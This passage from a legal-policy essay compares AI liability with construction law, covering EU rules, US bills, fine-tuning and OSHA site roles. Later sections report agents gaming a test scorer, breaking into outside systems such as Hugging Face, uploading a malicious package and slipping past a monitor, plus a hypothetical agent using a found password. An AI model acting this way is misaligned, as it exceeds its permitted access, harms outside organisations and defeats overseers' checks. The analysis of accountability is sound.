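The directive covers less than its treatment of software might suggest. Article 6 excludes damage to the defective product itself, as well as to property and data used only for professional purposes. It also excludes damage to a product from a defective component that the manufacturer built into it, which is close to the reasoning in *Murphy*. If the developer's model ruins the integrator's assistant, the integrator therefore has no claim under the directive for that loss.

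| Loss | Product Liability Directive | Negligence claim against the developer in England |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's injury and lost wages | Covered | Possible, with proof of carelessness |
| Personal health records that the assistant deletes from the patient's phone | Covered | Unsettled |
| Money a customer spends on an unsuitable medicine and never takes | Not covered | Usually not recoverable |
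| The chain's cost of rechecking old answers | Not covered | Usually not recoverable |
| The chain's lost sales after bad publicity | Not covered | Usually not recoverable |
| Corrupted records in the chain's own system | Not covered | Unsettled |
| The integrator's cost of replacing the model | Not covered | Usually not recoverable |

The directive leaves other national rules in place, so a business can still try a claim in contract or negligence. The result may depend on the country, since French law has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss, while German negligence law mostly excludes it. For most deployers, the realistic route will be a claim under their contract with the integrator, and businesses that negotiated that contract poorly can't rely on the directive instead.

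### Bills in the US Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer in federal court. They could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be liable for such a defect no matter how careful it had been. In a design case, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable.

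The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it goes well beyond the EU directive. The bill refers repeatedly to harm to businesses, but the section on who can sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers. A pharmacy chain that lost money might therefore have suffered "harm" but be unable to bring a claim. This looks like a drafting mistake, though it could be deliberate.

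The bill would also move liability upstream. The court would have to dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was before the court and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. This would protect the pharmacy chain more than the New South Wales rule protects a property developer. But the bill defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system, which would include both the integrator and the company that trained the model. It has no separate rule for component makers, so courts would still have to decide when the company that trained the model was responsible for a product the integrator built.

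In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill under which developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable to the injured person. The bill would treat a frontier AI developer as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

In the House, Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan calls the text a discussion draft, so it is a proposal for comment and not yet a bill before Congress. Hawley has announced another bill, which according to Roll Call would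 make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. That preference makes it more important to know which company people can sue, but Congress has made little progress on the question. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists the AI LEAD Act's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025 as the last action on the bill. If the bill doesn't pass in the next few weeks, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

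## Fine-tuning, updates and other changes after handover

An AI medication assistant that gave correct doses in March may give wrong ones in June because someone has retrained its model, connected new data or installed an update. The companies involved will then disagree about who was responsible for it by then. Builders have similar arguments with owners who alter their buildings, but construction contracts at least set a date when the job is finished.

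### When a builder's job ends

In England that date is called practical completion. A certifier, often the architect, issues a certificate when the building is ready for use apart from trifling defects. In *Mears v Costplan* (2019), a case about student rooms in Plymouth that were slightly too small, the Court of Appeal confirmed that a certifier shouldn't issue the certificate while there are visible defects of any importance. American contracts call roughly the same stage substantial completion.

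At handover, the owner takes possession of the building and usually insures it from then on, and the head contractor stops accruing damages for finishing late. A defects period also begins, usually six or twelve months in England and one year under the AIA's general conditions. If the owner reports a leaking window during this period, the head contractor has to come back and fix it.

A builder remains liable after the defects period, so an owner who finds bad wiring in year four can still sue. The claim eventually expires under a limitation period, which often starts when someone is injured or could have discovered the defect, or under a statute of repose, which starts at completion regardless of what anyone knew. In Texas, the repose period for builders is normally ten years from substantial completion. If a balcony collapses in year eleven, the injured person can't sue the builder, even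 though they had no claim before the collapse. New South Wales also has a ten-year limit for claims over defective building work.

Texas doesn't give this protection to whoever possesses or controls the building when the accident happens, so an owner can't ignore a rotten balcony for ten years and then use the building's age as a defense. The builder gets the protection because it left long ago and can no longer inspect or repair the building. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that runs its model on its own servers, because it can still inspect and repair the model.

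### When someone else alters the building

Suppose a shop owner hires a firm to remove an inside wall eight years after the shop was built, and the ceiling falls on a customer. If the wall was holding up the ceiling, the original builder has a good defence because the alteration caused the accident, and the firm that removed the wall will be liable. But if the ceiling joists were too weak from the start, the builder may still be liable, because the alteration did not weaken them.

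Changing a building can also bring new regulatory duties. In England, turning an office into flats is a "material change of use" under the Building Regulations. The person converting it must meet rules on matters such as fire safety, even if they don't move any walls, while the original builder has no new duties.

Two New York cases involve changes to machines that are closer to what fine-tuners sometimes do to models. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its production method, and a worker's hand went through the hole. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the design, because the machine had been safe when it was sold. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder injured a teenager after someone had removed its guard. The same court held that a manufacturer can still be liable for failing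 to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. By analogy, a developer might not be liable when a fine-tuner removes a model's safety training, but it would be wise to warn fine-tuners about the consequences.

### Becoming the provider under the AI Act

Under Article 25(1) of the EU's AI Act, a company takes over the provider's duties for an AI system already on the market or in use if it does one of these things:

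- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these works like the English rule on converting an office into flats. If the pharmacy chain bought a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours and then used it to answer questions about dosages, the chain could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any code. This assumes that the new use makes the chatbot a medical device that needs outside certification.

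Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the initial conformity assessment, the check required before a high-risk system is sold, and if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, this is probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether the modification is substantial if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings menu, or retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, though either could change who gets an interview.

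Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, because the test depends on what they foresaw in it. An integrator could state in its assessment that it will replace the underlying model from time to time, and describe the tests each replacement has to pass. Later replacements within those limits wouldn't count as substantial changes. Similarly, a builder might design foundations to carry two floors that the owner may add later.

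Experts disagree about how little it takes to change a system's purpose. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, think a company becomes a provider as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the results by hand. Schnurr is less sure about borderline cases, such as HR staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers, who would have to complete a conformity assessment. Schnurr's caution seems right for summaries, but there is little apparent reason to exempt a company that lets a chatbot choose the shortlist.

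The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification but was still preparing them in June 2026, according to Schnurr. Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would help them comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

### One third of the original compute

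Article 25(1) covers AI systems, so it doesn't clearly cover a fine-tuner that modifies a model and passes it on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to fill this gap. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute (number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

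Suppose the developer trained its model with 3×10²⁵ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. If the fine-tuner uses 10²¹ operations to train the model on drug data, it has used about 0.003 per cent of the original compute. It would have to do 10,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

If the fine-tuner doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the developer used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. In the example, this would lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 3.3×10²⁴, so a fine-tuner that knows less faces a stricter test. The fine-tuning in the example, at 10²¹ operations, would still be about 1/3,300 of the threshold.

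According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a fine-tuner that crosses the threshold only has to document its modification, including the new training data. The FAQ still gives the one-third figure, although the guidelines provide for its review. It adds that the guidelines don't bind the courts and apply only to the AI Act. The guidelines also exclude the original developer's later training from the test. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says such training is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

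The threshold is easy to apply. A start-up that fine-tunes a model for a weekend can be confident that it hasn't become a model provider. But the amount of work is a poor measure of danger. Removing a load-bearing wall can cost much less than a new kitchen, and a building inspector wouldn't approve it for that reason.

### Small amounts of training can have large effects

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews studies of fine-tuning, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Researchers found that they could undo a model's safety training at fairly low cost while keeping most of its abilities. In one study, they did this covertly through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless-looking data weakened the safety behaviour of both open-weight models and models available through an API, although nobody had intended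 it.

Small changes can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most of the techniques applied after training improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Hacker and Holweg also point to "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in ways its trainers didn't expect.

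These are older models, and developers have since worked on making their safeguards harder to remove. Laboratory results also don't show how often fine-tuning hurts anyone. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a company that modified a model had caused concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification. Still, the studies show that a fine-tuner can't assume its model is as safe as the original just because it did very little training.

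### Changed purpose and changed hazard

The AI Act mainly determines who must complete paperwork and tests. The European Union's Product Liability Directive will matter more to an injured patient. It has its own criteria for when someone who modifies a product becomes liable as a manufacturer.

Under Article 8(2), a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service. Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification as whatever product safety law treats as one. If that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk.

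Suppose the developer trained its model to send people with dosage questions to a pharmacist, and the fine-tuner trained it to answer them. That changes what the model does and creates a new hazard, so the fine-tuner could become a manufacturer even though it used very little compute. The fine-tuner's best counterargument is that the developer already foresaw medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment. Oddly, this means that the more carefully a developer considers what others may do to its model, the harder it becomes to treat them as new manufacturers. Even if the argument succeeds, the patient wouldn't necessarily go without compensation. The fine-tuner might still count as a manufacturer because it developed a component, and the integrator remains responsible for the finished assistant.

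It is uncertain whether the compute guideline affects who counts as a manufacturer under the directive. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is the relevant product safety law, so a new provider under the Act should automatically be a new manufacturer under the directive. A single definition would be simpler. But the Act's definition relies on comparing a change with an initial conformity assessment, which Schnurr notes general-purpose systems normally don't have. Without one, a court might reasonably use the directive's own test of purpose and hazard. The one-third threshold may therefore not protect a fine-tuner from an injured patient's claim.

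The tests can give different answers about whether a company that makes a change takes over the maker's role:

| Change | AI Act, Article 25(1) | One-third guideline | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuner trains a general model on drug data with 10²¹ operations | Unclear, because the article covers systems | Far below the threshold | Possible, unless the developer foresaw or authorised the change |
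| The pharmacy chain starts using a general chatbot for dosages | Yes, if the new use is high-risk | Irrelevant, because nobody trains a model | Possible |
| A company strips the safety training from an open-weight model and sells the result | Only if the result is a high-risk system | Probably far below the threshold | Likely |

A modifier that becomes a manufacturer has a defence under Article 11(1)(g) if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. Such a part is easy to identify in a building, where a firm that adds a conservatory doesn't have to pay if the old chimney falls down. This is harder with a model, because full fine-tuning can change weights throughout it and nobody can point to the part that contains dosages. A fine-tuner that uses an adapter is better off, since the original model stays unchanged. If the model gives a patient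 the wrong dose, the fine-tuner can switch off the adapter, ask the patient's question again and check whether the error remains.

### Proposals for a better test

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong for everyone the change affects. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review revealed major new risks. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the review, but fine-tuning on hate speech wouldn't, however little compute it took. The review would also cover changes that involve no training, such as a new system prompt or a connection to a different set of documents.

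This is a better measure of danger than compute, but it is less predictable than it looks. One of their examples is a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated manuals and could get workers killed. They conclude that the company that built it usually wouldn't become a model provider, because the fault lies in the documents and ordinary liability law already gives the company a reason to choose the right ones. That is sensible, but a small firm doing its own review might easily have decided otherwise. The same reasoning would presumably apply to the outdated leaflet in the medication case.

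Their suggestion for dividing liability may be more useful than their test for who becomes a provider. They would run the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If the original doesn't produce the harmful answer in a statistically significant number of cases, the modification must be the cause and the modifier should pay. If the original does, the developer is responsible, and if both contributed, both can be liable.

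The test may not show who caused a particular injury. For example, the original model might give a wrong dose once in 1,000 answers and the fine-tuned one four times. The fine-tuner has made the model worse, but nobody can tell whether a particular patient's wrong dose was one of the extra errors. The test also requires a copy of the original model, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers could deposit reference versions. If a developer hadn't deposited one, courts would presume that its model was at fault until it showed otherwise. This presumption would need new legislation, and it might pressure developers to make deposits even though the repository is voluntary.

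Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that fine-tuning is "capability reconfiguration" rather than ordinary use of a model, because it changes what the model can do and which risks it carries. Zhang would base liability on control over capabilities. Fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process, be separately responsible for their data, and be liable for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable. They would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

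The record-keeping would help a great deal in the medication case, where the fine-tuner's data may have caused the harm. But the general description seems too broad. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write in a friendlier tone hasn't reconfigured much, and given the studies on harmless-looking data, it is hard to say in advance which small fine-tuning jobs matter. A duty of care can vary with the job, because a court can expect less testing of a joke-writing model than of one that recommends medicines.

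Williams and colleagues are more reluctant to regulate fine-tuners, who are numerous and often small. They would start with voluntary guidance and require developers to consider how others might modify their models. If that proved inadequate, governments could add duties for fine-tuners of already regulated models who knowingly weaken the safeguards significantly, or who have other reasons to believe the risk could have become unacceptable. These fine-tuners would have to register, then show that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

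The obvious weakness is that a fine-tuner can damage safeguards by accident. The second condition covers some of these cases, such as when the developer has warned against a particular modification, but it doesn't cover a company that had no idea it was doing damage. That gap may be acceptable for a registration scheme, which can't sensibly include everyone who downloads a model. It would make a bad rule for compensation, because an accidental wrong dose harms the patient as much as a deliberate one. Williams and colleagues don't propose the rule for that purpose, and they leave a detailed analysis of liability law to others.

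### Software that nobody hands over

All of these proposals assume that one company finishes a model and another then changes it. With a hosted model, the developer may make the most important change. It can replace the version behind the medication assistant even if the integrator and the pharmacy chain change nothing. In construction, this would be like a window manufacturer keeping access to the building and replacing the glass after handover.

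An update that improves one AI system can cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. The first vendor updates its system to be more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tested with the old scores, so it may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. Possibly none of the vendors has made a substantial modification under the AI Act.

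The Product Liability Directive deals with updates through the idea of "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a product is within its manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else. Control also covers updates, components and modifications that the manufacturer provides or authorises a third party to provide. Under Article 7(2)(e), a court judging whether a product was defective considers the moment the product left that control. An ordinary window normally leaves the manufacturer's control on the day it leaves the factory, but a hosted model may still be under it when the harm occurs.

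In the medication case, suppose the assistant went on sale in March 2027 and worked well, the developer replaced the model in June, and the patient got the wrong dose in July. A manufacturer can normally escape liability under Article 11(1)(c) by proving that the defect probably wasn't there when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety. The developer therefore can't use the March version's good test results to defend the June model, or excuse leaving a known dosage fault unfixed by showing that the model met the standards of March.

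The integrator can't rely on them either. It probably authorised the June change by building its product on a service whose terms allow updates, so it answers to the patient for a model it may never have tested. This is harsh on a small company. It can partly protect itself by choosing a dated version of the model, which developers often offer, and testing the next one before switching. A contract that guarantees notice and time to test, like the GSA clause for federal buyers, would help more.

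Developers also retire old versions, which forces the integrator to move to another model, whereas a builder can't withdraw a ceiling after handover. Retirement can also destroy evidence. If the patient sues two years later and the developer hasn't kept the June version, nobody can run the patient's question through it again, and the comparison that Hacker and Holweg recommend becomes impossible.

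The meaning of "authorises" will also matter for fine-tuning. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service, runs the training on its own servers and hosts the result will struggle to argue that the modification was outside its control. If a court finds that it was within the developer's control, the developer can't avoid liability by saying the defect appeared later, and the fine-tuner doesn't become a manufacturer under Article 8(2). The fine-tuner could still be liable as the maker of a component. This gives the developer more responsibility than the machine's manufacturer had in *Robinson*, but the developer could have checked the training data or refused the job.

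### Time limits for a product that keeps changing

Article 16 of the directive gives an injured person three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company that could be liable. A patient who can't find out who made the model may therefore have longer to sue its developer than to sue the integrator. Under Article 17, the right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, unless the person has already started proceedings. The limit is 25 years if a personal injury took so long to appear that the person couldn't sue within ten years.

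The ten-year limit is much like a statute of repose, and it fits a building better than a hosted model. If the assistant went on sale in March 2027, the period ends in March 2037. A substantial modification restarts it, so a major change in 2032 would extend it to 2042. Ordinary updates don't seem to restart it. If the company made only small updates, a patient injured in 2038 by an update from the week before might be too late to sue under the directive.

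The patient could argue that ten years of small updates add up to a substantial modification, or that the current version counts as a new product. The article does not settle either point. Texas avoids a similar result for buildings by denying the protection to whoever is in control when the accident happens, and the EU could have done the same for software.

The restart may also help some people harmed by software that predates the directive. If a company substantially modifies an older assistant in 2027 and puts the new version on the market, a patient harmed by that version could argue that the directive applies.

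### Models that do leave the developer's control

An open-weight model is much closer to a finished building. Once the integrator has downloaded it, the developer can't change that copy, switch it off or see what anyone does with it. Unless somebody modifies it, the model will answer the patient's question in 2030 the same way it did on the day of release. The developer can therefore argue that a court should judge the model as it was at release, before any fine-tuner introduced a defect.

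A developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it and often doesn't know who has the old one. A builder who discovers a dangerous fault after completion at least knows where the building is. The patient might argue that the developer remains in control because publishing a correction shows an "ability to supply" updates, but this stretches the words quite far.

A licence that permits modification arguably authorises whatever fine-tuners do. If that were enough to show the developer's control over the changes, the developer of an open-weight model could be liable for modifications by thousands of strangers. An owner who tells a tenant that alterations are allowed hasn't approved the removal of a load-bearing wall, and it would make more sense for courts to require the developer's consent to a particular modification too.

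A developer still has some responsibility for its model after losing control of it. A developer that publishes its weights knows that some people will strip out the safety training, much as the maker of a meat grinder may know that shops take off the guard. Hacker and Holweg note that developers may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alterations or to warn about them. But Williams and colleagues think many of the precautions a developer could take with a hosted model, such as monitoring, would be impractical for open ones. They suggest that a fine-tuner with the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks it creates than one working through an API. For open-weight models, it therefore makes more sense to hold the fine-tuner, rather than the developer, responsible for the fine-tuner's changes.

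## Safety duties on a shared site and AI agents that exceed their instructions

The medication assistant has so far only answered questions. Many companies now use AI agents that can also send messages, change records and spend money. Suppose the pharmacy chain lets the assistant renew prescriptions and write to doctors' surgeries. The assistant finds a surgery's password in an old email, logs in and edits a patient's record so that a renewal will go through. Nobody told it to do this, and the surgery had not given it access.

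On a building site, one firm's work often endangers another firm's staff. A roofer might cut an opening that an electrician then falls through. Safety law gives each firm duties to prevent such accidents, and a regulator can penalise a firm for an unguarded opening before anybody has fallen.

### Four roles on an American site

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and issues citations, which usually carry fines. Under OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), inspectors first decide which role a firm had:

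- The creating employer caused the hazard.
- The exposing employer has its own workers near the hazard.
- The correcting employer is responsible for fixing it, like a carpentry firm that maintains the guardrails.
- The controlling employer has general authority over the site and can make other firms fix things. This is often the head contractor.

Inspectors then ask whether the firm did what its role requires. They can cite more than one firm for the same hazard. A firm can also have several roles. For example, a roofer that leaves a hole and sends its own staff to work beside it is both the creating employer and the exposing employer.

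An exposing employer that can't fix a hazard must ask a firm that can fix it to do so, warn its own workers, and protect them in another way. In one of OSHA's examples, a contractor's staff clean around a large hole in a factory floor, and the factory's operator refuses to install guardrails. The contractor still gets a citation, because it could have given its workers fall protection but didn't.

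A controlling employer has to take reasonable care, but less than it owes its own staff, and it needn't know the trade as well as the specialist it hired. For example, a head contractor asks a competent electrical subcontractor whether its equipment is safe. The subcontractor says yes, but one outlet has a hidden grounding fault. The head contractor gets no citation, because it had inspected the site often enough and had good reason to trust the answer. A different head contractor gets a citation because it keeps finding painters without fall protection and does nothing except tell them each time.

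A contract disclaimer alone doesn't stop a firm from being a controlling employer. OSHA gives the example of a construction manager whose contract gives it no right to enforce safety rules but lets it set the schedule. If a subcontractor asks to start later, once the guardrails are up, and the manager refuses, OSHA can cite the manager for the fall hazard. An architect who points out dangers but can't reject anyone's work is not a controlling employer.

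OSHA's website still listed the policy as current in August 2026, and Safety+Health's *Workplace exposure* notes that it has survived many court challenges. In *Acosta v. Hensel Phelps* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld OSHA's power to cite a controlling employer. The employer was the head contractor on a library project in Austin, Texas, where a lower-tier subcontractor's employees had worked beside an unprotected wall of earth.

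Two limits of the policy matter for AI. OSHA can cite only an exposing employer under the general duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards. To cite an employer in another role, it has to point to a specific standard, such as its rule on guardrails. A citation also doesn't compensate anyone. The injured electrician normally claims workers' compensation and may sue other firms on the site, using the citation as evidence where the state's courts allow it.

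### One named firm in Britain

British law requires the client to put one firm in charge before building starts. According to *Principal contractors*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the client appoints a principal contractor for any project involving more than one contractor. Under regulation 13 of *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, that firm must plan, manage and monitor the construction phase so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, the work doesn't endanger anyone. HSE's guidance still included this duty in July 2026.

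The principal contractor must consider the public as well as workers, and take the necessary steps to keep unauthorised people off the site. The other contractors keep their own safety duties and must follow the principal contractor's directions. If a commercial client doesn't appoint a principal contractor, it must perform those duties itself.

Breaking these regulations is a crime, but since 2013 a breach of British health and safety regulations hasn't normally given the injured person a claim by itself. They have to prove negligence, although the regulations help show what a careful firm would have done.

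### Who controls an AI agent?

To apply these roles to an AI agent, a regulator would need to know who could limit what the agent did. In the pharmacy example, the controls might look like this:

| Control | Pharmacy chain | Integrator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Grants accounts and access to records | Chooses the agent's tools | Can train the model to refuse some actions |
| Network access | Controls its own systems | Usually decides what the agent can reach | Decides if it hosts the agent |
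| Monitoring | Hears from patients and staff | Can log the agent's actions | Can see requests to a hosted model |
| Shutdown | Can cancel the accounts | Can take the service offline | Can suspend the integrator's access |

The integrator looks most like the controlling employer, because it chooses the agent's tools and connections. By OSHA's reasoning, a clause that makes the chain responsible for "all agent actions" wouldn't change that. The chain could be a creating employer if it left the password where the agent could read it. It is also the closest match to an exposing employer, because its patients rely on the agent.

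A developer that only answers requests over an API is harder to classify, because it can cut off the whole service but can't decide which records the agent opens. It probably has the duties of a correcting employer for faults in its own model, and it is closer to being the controlling employer if it also hosts the agent and manages its connections. The developer of an open-weight model keeps only one of these controls, the refusals it trained into the model.

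Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, address similar questions using the American law on principals, the people or companies that delegate tasks to agents. A principal can be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising an agent. If an AI agent picks other agents to do part of the job and chooses badly, Gabison and Xian would usually treat this as the principal's failure to supervise. A principal with enough control can also be vicariously liable, but only when the agent acted within its job.

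That condition is a problem for the surgery because the chain would argue that breaking into another organisation's computers was never part of the assistant's job. The surgery would do better to claim careless supervision, because then it can ask why the agent could read old emails and why nobody was checking its actions.

The comparison with human agents is limited. Under agency law, both sides are expected to agree to the relationship, and Gabison and Xian point out that an AI agent can't meaningfully do that. This is one reason many scholars prefer to treat AI failures as product defects and hold the provider liable. The user of an agent often can't spot or fix a defect. But a provider can't predict every use, so Gabison and Xian want legislators and courts to settle the basic liabilities first, then let the companies divide the risk by contract.

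Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, two Australian legal scholars, apply ideas from systems safety to fault in AI value chains. This branch of engineering treats many accidents as a failure to control how parts interact, even when no single part is broken. The surgery break-in fits this description. An agent that tries hard to finish its task, an old email containing a password and an open network connection may each seem harmless, but they are dangerous together. A court therefore has good reason to look beyond the first careless company it finds. Systems safety doesn't settle which company had to prevent the combination, but OSHA's roles define that duty more clearly.

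### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Several AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

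METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some had tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the scorer instead. They put much of their effort into defeating a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face later said five customer datasets were involved.

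OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to search its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that had happened in January. All four happened in environments built by one outside partner, which the July report names as Irregular. Anthropic had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet.

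Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

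| Question | OpenAI's July incident | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the model? | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who ran the test environment? | OpenAI | Irregular built it and Anthropic tested its models in it |
| Who could stop the agents? | OpenAI, while Hugging Face could only defend its own systems | Anthropic, and presumably Irregular by closing the connection |
| Who suffered harm? | Hugging Face and some of its customers | Outside organisations that had no part in the tests |

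OpenAI had nearly every role in its incident. It created the hazard, controlled the test and was best placed to correct the problem. OpenAI's technical report concludes that safeguards the company already used in production would have detected the attack as unsafe. A head contractor in a similar position would find it hard to explain why it had not installed guardrails it already owned.

Even here, outsiders have trouble working out who was involved, whereas a building inspector could ask for a list of the firms on site. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face had to correct its account of the third parties. The benchmark's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test, and an unknown party had set up another system that featured in the incident.

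METR's report can't settle the full extent of OpenAI's responsibility either. Three researchers spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. The inquiry did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

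Anthropic's incidents involve two companies, so they test the four roles better. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it. In OSHA's terms, whoever set up the connection looks like the creating employer, and Anthropic, which could halt the tests, looks like the controlling employer.

The head contractor that trusted its electrician had inspected regularly and asked a direct question. Anthropic might compare itself to that contractor, but it concedes that both companies could have checked the connection before the tests and watched the logs as they ran. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left time to step in. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records and about six months after the earliest incident.

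In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised that view in September, after further analysis found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer clues, Mythos 5 continued to take harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

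The change matters for liability because a reckless model is a fault in Anthropic's own product. If the open connection had been the whole explanation, Anthropic could have blamed whoever set it up. The connection and the model can both be causes, just as a missing guardrail and a drunk crane driver can both contribute to the same accident.

Monitoring may also be less dependable than a site inspection. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic has since set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

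Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the institute chose to give the model that access, it fits the controlling role better than Anthropic does, although Anthropic built the model.

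### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua reports that the suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

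California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If California proves that OpenAI had seen many earlier escapes, the company will resemble the head contractor that kept finding the painters without fall protection.

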